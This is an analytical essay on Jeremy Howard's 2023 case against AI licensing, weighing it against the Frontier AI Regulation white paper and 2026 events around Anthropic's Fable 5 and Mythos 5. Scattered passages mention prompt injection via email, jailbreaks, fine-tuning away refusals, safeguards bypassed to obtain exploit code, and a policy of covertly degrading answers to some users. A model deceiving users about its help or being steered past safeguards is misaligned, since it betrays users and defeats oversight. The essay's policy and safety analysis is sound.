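# Jeremy Howard's essay "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023)

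## The licensing proposals of 2023 and how the essay came to be written

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is a long essay against proposals to require developers of the most capable AI models to get a government licence. Howard published it on 10 July 2023, a few days after the white paper it mainly criticises, *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). He is an entrepreneur, programmer and teacher who co-founded fast.ai, a research and teaching group that tries to make deep learning (training large neural networks, the method behind current AI models) accessible to more people. He had been trying for years to get more people to use the technique. In a 2018 conference talk, *Some Thoughts on Deep Learning and Infosec*, he complained that security engineers were neglecting methods that academics already understood well.

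When the essay appeared, licensing already had prominent supporters, including speakers at a US Senate hearing on 16 May and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. Shahar Avin, one of the white paper's authors, wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023) that "everyone is talking about AI regulation". Markus Anderljung, the white paper's lead author, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that since the release of ChatGPT the public and policymakers had come to take AI more seriously than he had expected.

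### Terms

A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Howard calls this full access and contrasts it with use through a restricted service such as a chatbot, where the company keeps the weights and decides what users may do.

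Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does. A company can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can use it to remove those refusals. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Howard's essay and the white paper mostly call such models "open source", and the white paper includes models whose terms of release forbid certain uses. Licensing here means requiring a developer to get government permission before deploying a model, or even before training it. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

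### The white paper

The white paper, which Howard shortens to "FAR", has 24 authors from research institutes, universities, a law firm and AI companies. Seven list OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations. According to a note on the first page, individual authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

Their subject is the frontier model, a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, and escaping human control by deception. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think any model then in use had such capabilities, but they thought it prudent to assume that the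 next generation might.

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why these models need rules of their own. They call the first the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add compute and data, a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Anderljung's example in the 80,000 Hours interview was arithmetic. Models do very badly at tasks such as multiplying three-digit numbers, then suddenly manage them at some larger scale. Users also find abilities after release, which tests before release may miss. For example, someone discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers considerably.

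Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had already disputed the abrupt jumps that year, arguing that they come largely from all-or-nothing scoring and that a measure giving partial credit would show steady progress. The white paper replies that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes, are often the ones people care about, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict them. This answers the practical point, because learning afterwards that a dangerous skill grew gradually does little to help a regulator who could not forecast it.

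The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users find prompts that get round its refusals. An outsider can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it leak its owner's data. Whether an output is harmful also often depends on who asked for it, since a company and a propagandist both need persuasive copy.

Proliferation is another problem. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Models spread when developers release the weights, competitors reproduce the results or someone steals a copy. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMa model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less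 than $600 fine-tuning LLaMa to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that such imitations fall short of the original.

The authors conclude from these problems that regulation has to cover a model's development as well as its use, and they propose three building blocks for such regulation.

"Frontier AI Regulation" first proposes safety standards, which experts, academics, companies and consumer representatives would write together. An initial set would have developers assess a model for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders test it, match the terms of release to the risk found, and keep monitoring it after release. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions is at the bottom of the paper's risk scale, and frontier regulation would not apply to it. An assistant able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself is at the top, and the paper says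 its developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it. The paper counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could already do without it, a test now usually called marginal risk.

Regulators also need to see what developers are doing, hence the second block: disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The last block is compliance, and here the authors describe a ladder of increasingly strict measures:

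- Companies certify themselves against voluntary standards. The authors expect this to be insufficient for frontier models.
- A supervisory authority makes the standards compulsory, names offenders, fines them and in bad cases shuts them out of the market.
- A developer needs a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.
- A developer needs a licence to train the model at all. The precedents are rarer, but US law already requires special certification for experimental aircraft and registration for people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

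Anderljung and colleagues hold that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They say that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They want requirements light enough for new entrants, with subsidies for small organisations if necessary, and they list regulatory capture (when a regulator comes to favour the firms it regulates) and the centralization of power among the scheme's risks. Under their proposal, governments could start on standards and reporting at once. Howard replied sharply to the white paper's conclusion that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Given the conditions on licensing, that conclusion reads more naturally as a call to start on standards and reporting than as a call for licences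 straight away.

An appendix to "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests a possible exemption for any model trained with less than about 10^26 FLOP, so that small and academic developers would not have to wonder whether the rules cover them. That much compute would have cost nearly $100 million or more, and was perhaps more than any existing model had used, in which case every existing model would have been exempt. The paper identifies two weaknesses in a fixed threshold. Algorithms improve each year, so riskier models could gradually be trained with less compute than the threshold. Someone could also download an open-weight model from below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. To address this second problem, the paper suggests some minimal requirements for openly releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, open releases would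 face some requirements from 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, while closed models of the same size would face none.

The white paper is more favorable to open release in general than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It calls open release potentially "an important public good", because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold their developers to account. For frontier models, however, the paper argues that it may be prudent to withhold potentially dangerous capabilities from open release until developers can show that deployment is safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker can issue a patch.

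### The European Parliament's draft

Howard's second target was much closer to becoming law. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament passed its *Artificial Intelligence Act* by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This text was a negotiating position, and Parliament still had to agree a final version with the member states' governments. The Official Journal later printed the amendments as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The relevant amendment added Article 28b, on foundation models.

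Article 28b would have required a company or group, before releasing a foundation model, to show how it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks, check its training data for bias, involve independent experts in evaluating the model, write technical documentation to be kept for ten years, and register the model in an EU database. These duties would have applied to models under free and open-source licences too. Developers would have had to comply and register but not wait for permission, so this was not licensing in the white paper's sense. But Article 28b had no compute threshold, so it would have covered foundation models far smaller than those the white paper addressed.

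A month earlier, Paul Keller had examined the committee version in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023). He observed that the European Commission had set out to regulate particular high-risk uses of AI, but Parliament was now regulating the technology as well. The committee had exempted open-source components but excluded foundation models from the exemption. Keller also found a contradiction between an introductory recital, which says that putting open-source components in a public repository does not count as placing them on the market, and Article 28b, which applies whatever the form of distribution. A volunteer group publishing a model could not tell whether the duties applied to it. Keller expected only the largest companies to manage the burden.

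### From red-team review to essay

Howard explains in an appendix that the essay began as a red-team review of the white paper it criticises, a deliberate search for weaknesses like those security specialists carry out on computer systems. He thinks policy proposals should get the same treatment because their risks are hard to foresee. Anderljung and another lead author, Jade Leung of OpenAI, agreed to the review and sent him drafts before publication. When the Parliament's text appeared, and others asked him to look at similar private proposals from elsewhere, he widened the review to cover the regulation of model development in general.

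Howard worked closely on the essay with Eric Ries, the entrepreneur who wrote *The Lean Startup*. He reports discussing the issues with over 70 people, from fields including AI safety and capabilities research, cybersecurity, economics and regulation, and looking at more than 300 academic papers. The reviewers he thanks include Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He gives special thanks to Yonadav Shavit, one of the white paper's 24 authors, for helping him strengthen the case against it.

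Howard also gave feedback on the white paper, and its acknowledgments list both him and Clark. He does not say which passages, if any, changed because of his review, and being thanked for feedback does not imply agreement on either side. Still, the two sides had read each other's arguments before publication, which is unusual in a dispute of this kind.

He had also written on the subject before, with less certainty. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that another group could train an equivalent in a month on rented chips for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore give society a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed.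 He compared a release without warning to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before anybody has had a chance to fix it, and he was reluctant to make such releases normal in AI. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while small organisations that might help to defend against it could not. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" on whether OpenAI should release the model. The 2023 white paper argues for delay using essentially the same comparison with security practice that made him hesitate in 2019.

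The second piece, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), came six weeks before the essay. It replied to a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that a "rogue human" using AI would be a danger much sooner than a rogue AI. They did not dismiss extreme risks, and they supported precautions. But they objected that the industry leaders who signed the statement were the people best placed to gain power from AI, and that the regulations those leaders proposed would entrench that power.

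The July essay develops that complaint into a full argument. Howard thinks that if AI progress levels off, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, which society could live with. He therefore focuses on the possibility that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, in which case the white paper's conditions for licensing would presumably hold. He reasons that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safe models must deny the public access to the weights and leave it with narrow services. People inside a few companies would still have full access, which would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else. Rivals would spend the $100 million or so that he thought it took to train their own model, or they would steal one. Licensing would fail to contain the technology and would concentrate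 power so severely that the imbalance could destroy society. He would rather have governments regulate what people do with AI, require disclosure and support open models, trusting the public with the technology as Enlightenment thinkers had wanted to trust it with education and the vote. He uses "Dislightenment" to mean giving up that trust in exchange for a promise of safety.

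## The argument that licensing concentrates power

Howard sets aside the future in which AI progress levels off and argues about the one in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. He skips the case between them, in which a model might help a malicious amateur start a pandemic even though full access to it would give its developer little more than a commercial advantage. Several of the dangers in the white paper are of this kind, and Howard's warning about a ruinous gap in power does not apply to them. For these dangers, he proposes securing the laboratories and equipment that an attacker would need.

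In the extreme case of very powerful AI, Howard argues that public access would be restricted because no one could guarantee that a model wouldn't be misused. He expects rivals to respond by training a model, stealing one or working their way into an organisation that has one. He also claims that people with full access would use a model to build its successor, so their lead would keep growing, and that only surveillance of all the world's computers could stop their rivals.

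### From the guarantee to the growing lead

In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues would let a model's assessed risk decide the terms of its release, from no restrictions to no release. They do not ask for a guarantee of harmlessness. A computer would easily pass their test, even though someone can use it to email a blackmail threat, as in Howard's example. A model with no known severe risks but much uncertainty might count as safe after, say, 12 months of monitoring. The lack of a guarantee would therefore rule out public access only for models whose worst uses are catastrophic.

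Howard has a good point about models with dangerous capabilities. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the safeguards away, so an open model could never offer the same assurance as an approved closed model trained in exactly the same way. "Frontier AI Regulation" proposes holding back open release of dangerous capabilities until developers can demonstrate safety, and on Howard's reasoning they might never be able to.

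Howard argues that insiders would have an advantage over everyone else. They can fine-tune the model freely, study its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and edit its weights. They can also use it to produce training data and improve training methods, as Google had already used AI to design better neural networks. Better models attract more users, whose activity supplies more data. If most of what people read and wrote passed through a company's secret model, the company could also shape their beliefs, and it would know far more than the governments trying to regulate it. The white paper's disclosure rules and audits would help governments narrow that gap in knowledge, but they would do little for the public.

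Most of these mechanisms do not depend on a licensing law. Howard lists Google's data, in-house chips and data centres among the forces towards centralization. Licensing would add a barrier for newcomers and a board that decides who may build the most advanced models. He thinks this board could become the most powerful group in the world. The policy question is how much concentration licensing would add to what money and data would produce anyway. Howard does not estimate this, although advocates of open models ask for the same kind of comparison when they ask about marginal risk.

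He also borrows a list of five risks from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build state-of-the-art models:

- Monoculture may worsen security, since one flaw in a widely used model affects every product built on it.
- Outcomes may become homogeneous. If all employers screen applicants with the same model, the same people may lose out everywhere.
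- A few companies would define the boundaries of acceptable speech.
- They could influence attitudes and opinions.
- They could capture their regulator.

Licensing would cause all five harms even if AI never became immensely powerful. Howard therefore probably understates the damage in that future when he describes it as some regulatory capture that "we can live with".

### Training a rival model or stealing one

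Howard estimated that training a frontier model costs $100 million. He compared this with the $7 billion in annual revenue that he said even the smallest company on the "Fortune Global 2000" earns, which makes the cost 1.4% of revenue. He presumably meant the Forbes Global 2000, which ranks companies on profits, assets and market value as well as sales, so a place on it does not imply any particular revenue.

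In a footnote, Howard considers a much higher cost. The start-up Inflection had raised $1.3 billion and planned to spend most of it on chips. For a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, $1.3 billion is 19% of revenue, and at a 10% profit margin it would take nearly two years of profits. A company would need about $91 billion in revenue for the share to be only 1.4%. Howard still thought that hundreds of companies could pay.

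The economics have since become harder for outsiders. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of the "enormous cost" of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competition drives down margins. Howard assumes that the rules would stop an outsider from offering its model to the public, so it would have to justify the whole cost by internal use. Ball also wrote of data centres costing $100 billion, about 14 times the annual revenue of Howard's example company, though such sites serve customers as well as train models. As costs rise, fewer outsiders can train a rival model, with or without a licensing law. Howard anticipates this in a footnote, and he concludes that theft would then be the only way to compete.

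Howard's example also does not distinguish between requiring a licence to deploy a model widely and requiring one to train it. A company that trained a model for its own staff without a licence might comply with the first rule. Under the second, the white paper's strictest option, it would break the law as soon as it started training.

His expectation of theft has held up better. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were making this a priority. Outsiders without access to a model's weights can also train their own model on its answers, which developers call distillation. According to The Next Web's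 *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its open-weight model Kimi K3.

The easier a model is to copy, the harder it is to keep a monopoly on it. Howard's "haves" include criminals, governments, people who download leaked weights from hackers' sites, and everyone who copies from them. If leaks are that common, the people left without the technology are mainly those who obey the law. That would be a bad result, but it differs from a few companies holding the technology permanently, and evidence for it makes such a monopoly less likely.

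### Volunteers' computers and surveillance

Howard claims that governments could not enforce limits on training compute, because people around the world could pool their computers over the internet. Gamers own the same kind of chips that AI developers use, and he wrote in 2023 that more of the world's computing capacity was used for games than for AI. He cites as precedents Folding@Home and SETI@Home, in which volunteers lent their computers to scientific research.

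A rough calculation shows the scale, using the white paper's suggested threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that a gaming card can sustain 3 × 10^13 operations per second. The training run would take

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^12 card-seconds,

or about 106,000 years on a single card. A million cards cooperating perfectly would need 39 days. At 5% of that efficiency they would need a little over two years.

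Volunteers might own enough chips, but coordinating them is much harder. SETI@Home could send each volunteer a separate piece of radio recording to analyse, but computers training one model have to keep combining their changes to the same weights. Home internet connections are far slower for this than the links inside a data centre. Howard mentions a decentralized cloud built by the company Together, and research suggesting that this approach can go "a long way", but neither is an example of a frontier model trained on volunteers' machines.

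Howard concludes that bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers" are the only ways to achieve the compliance the white paper wants. In support he quotes a paper by Yonadav Shavit on monitoring AI chips. Shavit wrote that exhaustive hardware-level enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". His objection is to exhaustive enforcement, however. Governments could delay or prevent many large training runs by watching large data centres, and they could prosecute the public organisers of a campaign to recruit a million gamers. Some runs would still escape enforcement. Whether that defeats the purpose depends on how much harm a single model from such a run could do, and in Howard's extreme case that harm is large.

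Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme partly relies on frontier training remaining expensive. If millions of people could train frontier models, they write, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses. So on their view, successful volunteer training would be a reason to change the policy and would not require anyone to monitor every computer.

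### Whether the white paper ignored the problem

Howard accuses the white paper of failing to address the "huge, gaping problem" of unequal access. In a footnote, he softens this criticism but extends it beyond the paper, saying he had not seen the problem mentioned or addressed anywhere.

In section 5 of the first version of the white paper, on uncertainties and limitations, Anderljung and colleagues already warn that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies. They want authorities to be able to stop abuses of market dominance, and governments to support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems. They also warn that corrupt or authoritarian governments, or narrow political interests, could abuse the power to restrict AI, and they ask where the regulator should be housed and what checks it would need. To guard against regulatory capture, they recommend institutions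 that can resist private interests, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any measures take effect.

Howard was therefore wrong if he meant that the paper overlooked concentration of power, but he has a stronger case if he meant that it offered no adequate remedy. Competition law can punish a company for abusing its position, but the company keeps the full model. Wider access to low-risk systems leaves the public with roughly the safe, limited services that Howard complains about. The paper also gives only a paragraph near the end to a danger that its strongest measure would create.

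Howard's main disagreement with "Frontier AI Regulation" is about priorities. The paper treats concentration of power as a side effect to manage, while Howard thinks it could be worse than the dangers licensing is meant to prevent. He does not say what governments should do if he is wrong about a particular model and it turns out to be more like a weapon than like the vote.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

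A wide gap in access can open up without a licensing law. On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers (automated filters) that block requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners that defend important software. Nobody outside the company was meant to have the weights. Anthropic kept a similar arrangement for the models' successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it released later that year.

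The company also restricted help with building frontier models. In the original wording of the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would make Fable less effective at such work without telling the user. It might do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a light form of fine-tuning. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

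Howard responded the next day with a proposal, which Willison (2026) reproduces. He wrote that if the aim is to slow AI's self-improvement, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else should have access to it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research while promising to "sabotage" others who tried. He added that he did not want a slowdown himself and would rather "open it up and democratize it".

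His account of Anthropic's policy was largely accurate on the day he wrote it. "Sabotage" is his word, but it fairly describes deliberately giving worse answers and hiding the fact. The limits were narrower than the word might suggest, targeting work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and AI chips. Anthropic said they should not affect the vast majority of AI research. He was also right about the company's own use. Anthropic's system card describes extensive staff use of Mythos 5 before release, including research on steering the company's models.

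The secrecy lasted about two days. On 11 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The company would now visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The word "sabotage" is no longer accurate after that change, but Anthropic still reserved the use of its best model for building frontier AI to itself.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason, saying it feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the blocked category as help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms forbid. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that critics suspected Anthropic of wanting to protect its lead. Anthropic may well have had both motives. Nathan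 Lambert, an AI researcher, suggested in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and non-profit researchers should get access without the safeguards. This would address much of the safety concern, because Anthropic could check who the researchers were. It would also leave less of AI research inside one company.

Howard's proposal directly addresses the growing lead and does not require anyone to publish weights. But he was wrong to say that "by definition" the frontier would not advance. A rival could use the best model to build a better one. The restriction would then apply to the rival, the former leader could use the new model, and the frontier would keep advancing as companies overtook each other. The leader could also continue its research with people and older models. The proposal would still stop a company from using its best model to extend its own lead.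 Outsiders would need a way to check compliance, and Howard does not suggest one.

Anthropic had already said on 4 June, according to the Center for AI Safety, that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that any slowdown had to be coordinated worldwide so that the least cautious developers could not catch up. Howard's proposal asks the leading developer to take that risk. A company could refuse because it trusts its own precautions more than its rivals' or because it wants to stay ahead, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

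### The government's order

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for every customer because it could not check nationalities in real time. As Anthropic described the order, nothing in it stopped the company's American staff from using the models, so for a time the government had widened the gap between insiders and everyone else.

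The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models, quicker warning of serious misuse, and computing power for government testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

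The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the measure as a licence requirement, which the Commerce Department dropped in return for security commitments. In effect, the government had required a licence for access to a model already on sale. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Ball complained of a market in which developers could serve only "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

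The June order supports Howard's fear that officials will decide who may use the best models. It is weaker evidence against the white paper's form of licensing, because the government acted without such a scheme. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence and no details of the national security concern. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A licensing statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might give officials less arbitrary power than they used in June. Howard compares licensing with open access, but if governments are going to intervene anyway, the fairer comparison may be with improvised orders like this one.

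### How far outsiders are behind

Open-weight models limit how much power a company or government gains by restricting access. The Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web. Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's tests is only weak evidence that open models had caught up, since Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, produced the same exploit demonstration. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

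A delay of months is much less than the lasting monopoly Howard feared, but how much it matters depends on how fast the leaders are progressing. In its June system card, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and that testing by METR, an independent evaluator, was consistent with its assessment. If the feedback loop Howard described did double the pace, an outsider who stayed six months behind would be missing about twice as much progress as before.

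## Open models as a defence, and the comparison with the Enlightenment

Instead of licensing, Howard proposes giving everyone the full models, and he supports this with a comparison from history. For most of the past, he writes, societies reserved dangerous tools such as education and political power for an elite they trusted to keep everyone safe. Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone got an education and the vote. Societies widened access to both over the next couple of centuries and were better off for it. Howard thinks people should now ask the same question about the full power of AI.

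### Trusting the public

Howard says opponents of the Enlightenment relied on a low opinion of human nature. He quotes the French philosopher Joseph de Maistre, who held that man left to himself is "too wicked to be free". He thinks the results of the Enlightenment proved de Maistre wrong. He sees the same mistake in what sociologists call "elite panic", the tendency of people in authority to assume that the public will behave badly in a disaster and needs controlling. As a counterexample, he cites the writer Rebecca Solnit's account of how the 1985 Mexico City earthquake turned people against one-party rule and revived civil society. The "dislightenment" of his title means handing control of AI to a few out of such fear.

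The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the essay's abstract in a Marginal Revolution post, *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment*, with the comment "let us not forget these basic truths". He added no argument of his own, though the comparison with the Enlightenment needs support.

Someone can reject de Maistre entirely and still support licensing, because they need only believe that a few people are malicious and that a sufficiently powerful model would let one of them do enormous harm. One malicious voter among millions changes almost nothing, because an election adds up everybody's choices, but the worst user of a weapon can matter more than all the others.

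Suppose that N people have full access to a model, a fraction p of them try to cause a catastrophe with it, and a fraction q of those attempts succeed. The expected number of catastrophes is N × p × q. With 100 million users, one malicious person in a million and one success per thousand attempts, this gives

10^8 × 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 0.1.

A one-in-ten chance of a serious email fraud would be worth accepting for open access, but a one-in-ten chance of an engineered pandemic would not. The other 99,999,900 users mean well, but they reduce the danger only if they help to stop the attempts, which would lower q. So the historical comparison cannot settle the matter unless Howard is also right that open access helps defenders.

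Similarly, the research on elite panic is a reason to distrust officials who expect ordinary people to misbehave in an emergency, but it has little bearing on the rare person who plans an attack. Countries that gave everyone the vote also kept some restrictions. The United States, for example, requires people who hold dangerous pathogens to register.

The comparison is more convincing as an argument against concentrating power. Wider suffrage took power away from a small group, and a company with sole control of an immensely powerful AI would resemble the elites whom Enlightenment thinkers opposed.

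### The atom bomb and the vote

In the summer of 2023, Howard debated the white paper with two of its lead authors, Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, at a webinar held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung was head of policy. According to GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, Anderljung and O'Keefe summarised the paper, and Howard then commented on it. Irene Solaiman, policy director of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also commented.

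O'Keefe later recalled that the authors had pressed Howard on whether he would still think it good to release a particular AI system openly if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like voting. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought this a perfectly fine position, but he objected that the answer left out what the right policy would be if Howard were wrong, and how uncertain people are about any given system.

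O'Keefe's objection is sound. Howard's answer was reasonable for the models of 2023, which the white paper's authors did not consider that dangerous either. But they were asking about a future model, and a policy on open release needs some way to recognise a dangerous model. O'Keefe accepted a general presumption in favour of open release, with exceptions, and conceded that the paper should have said more about centralization.

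### Many defenders

Howard bases his security argument on the premise that most people are not "Bad Guys". If everyone has the best models, he expects most people to use them to create and protect. He asks readers to imagine the leading academics in cybersecurity, bioweapons and social engineering studying AI safety with full access and publishing everything they find, and to compare that with a handful of people at one company. He cites open-source software, which runs nearly every website, as a precedent. He adds that security experts consider "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection, ineffective and dangerous.

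One of this argument's two claims is that outsiders will find faults in the model itself. They probably will, and full access helps them, but repairing the faults is harder than with ordinary software. When someone finds a security hole in a web server, the maintainers publish a patch, and server owners install it to protect themselves. A developer can also publish a corrected model, but someone who wants to misuse the old one has no reason to update, because the harm falls on others. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer cannot revoke existing copies of the weights and normally cannot see how people use them.

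Howard also claims that people with good models will find and repair weaknesses elsewhere, for example in banking software. Patches do work on weaknesses of this kind, and Anderljung and colleagues partly agree with him. They say in a footnote to the white paper that automated discovery of software flaws could eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

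The maxim about obscurity does not decide the question either. It warns against systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work, but security specialists still keep passwords secret and delay disclosing new flaws. The white paper compares delaying open release to this delay in disclosure. The analogy is good for hacking, because developers can repair the software a model could attack before the model is released. It is weaker for biology, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in a few weeks.

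### Marginal risk

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to judge such cases. The 25 authors included Percy Liang, who had reviewed Howard's essay, and Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, who had written with Howard the year before. To assess marginal risk, they compared open models with closed models or older tools such as web search, and they set out six steps for each kind of misuse:

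1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those studies could not show an increase in the dangers, not that the dangers were imaginary. In their own two examples, they found that open image models had already made it much easier to produce fake sexual images of real people, and that defending against this looked hard. But they judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because hackers had long had tools for this and the researchers knew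 of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model.

The second judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The authors also warned that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

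By 2026 the models had improved a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government testing bodies, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real companies would be harder targets.

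These results partly support the assumption that defenders keep better tools, because the strongest models were closed. But the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, and most defenders have only the public versions. The low 2024 rating no longer matches what open models can do, although the method behind it is still useful.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers may be able to make an open model harder to retrain for harm by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They compiled a list of terms from specialist papers and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. In the strictest version they dropped every such document, about 8% of the main training set. In another they had a small classifier recheck some of the flagged documents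 and kept those it judged harmless. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

The filtered models did much worse on questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making bioweapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant texts. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards added after training.

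O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model trained on filtered data could still use the dangerous material when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning tests used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models, so an attacker with a larger budget could fine-tune on much more data.

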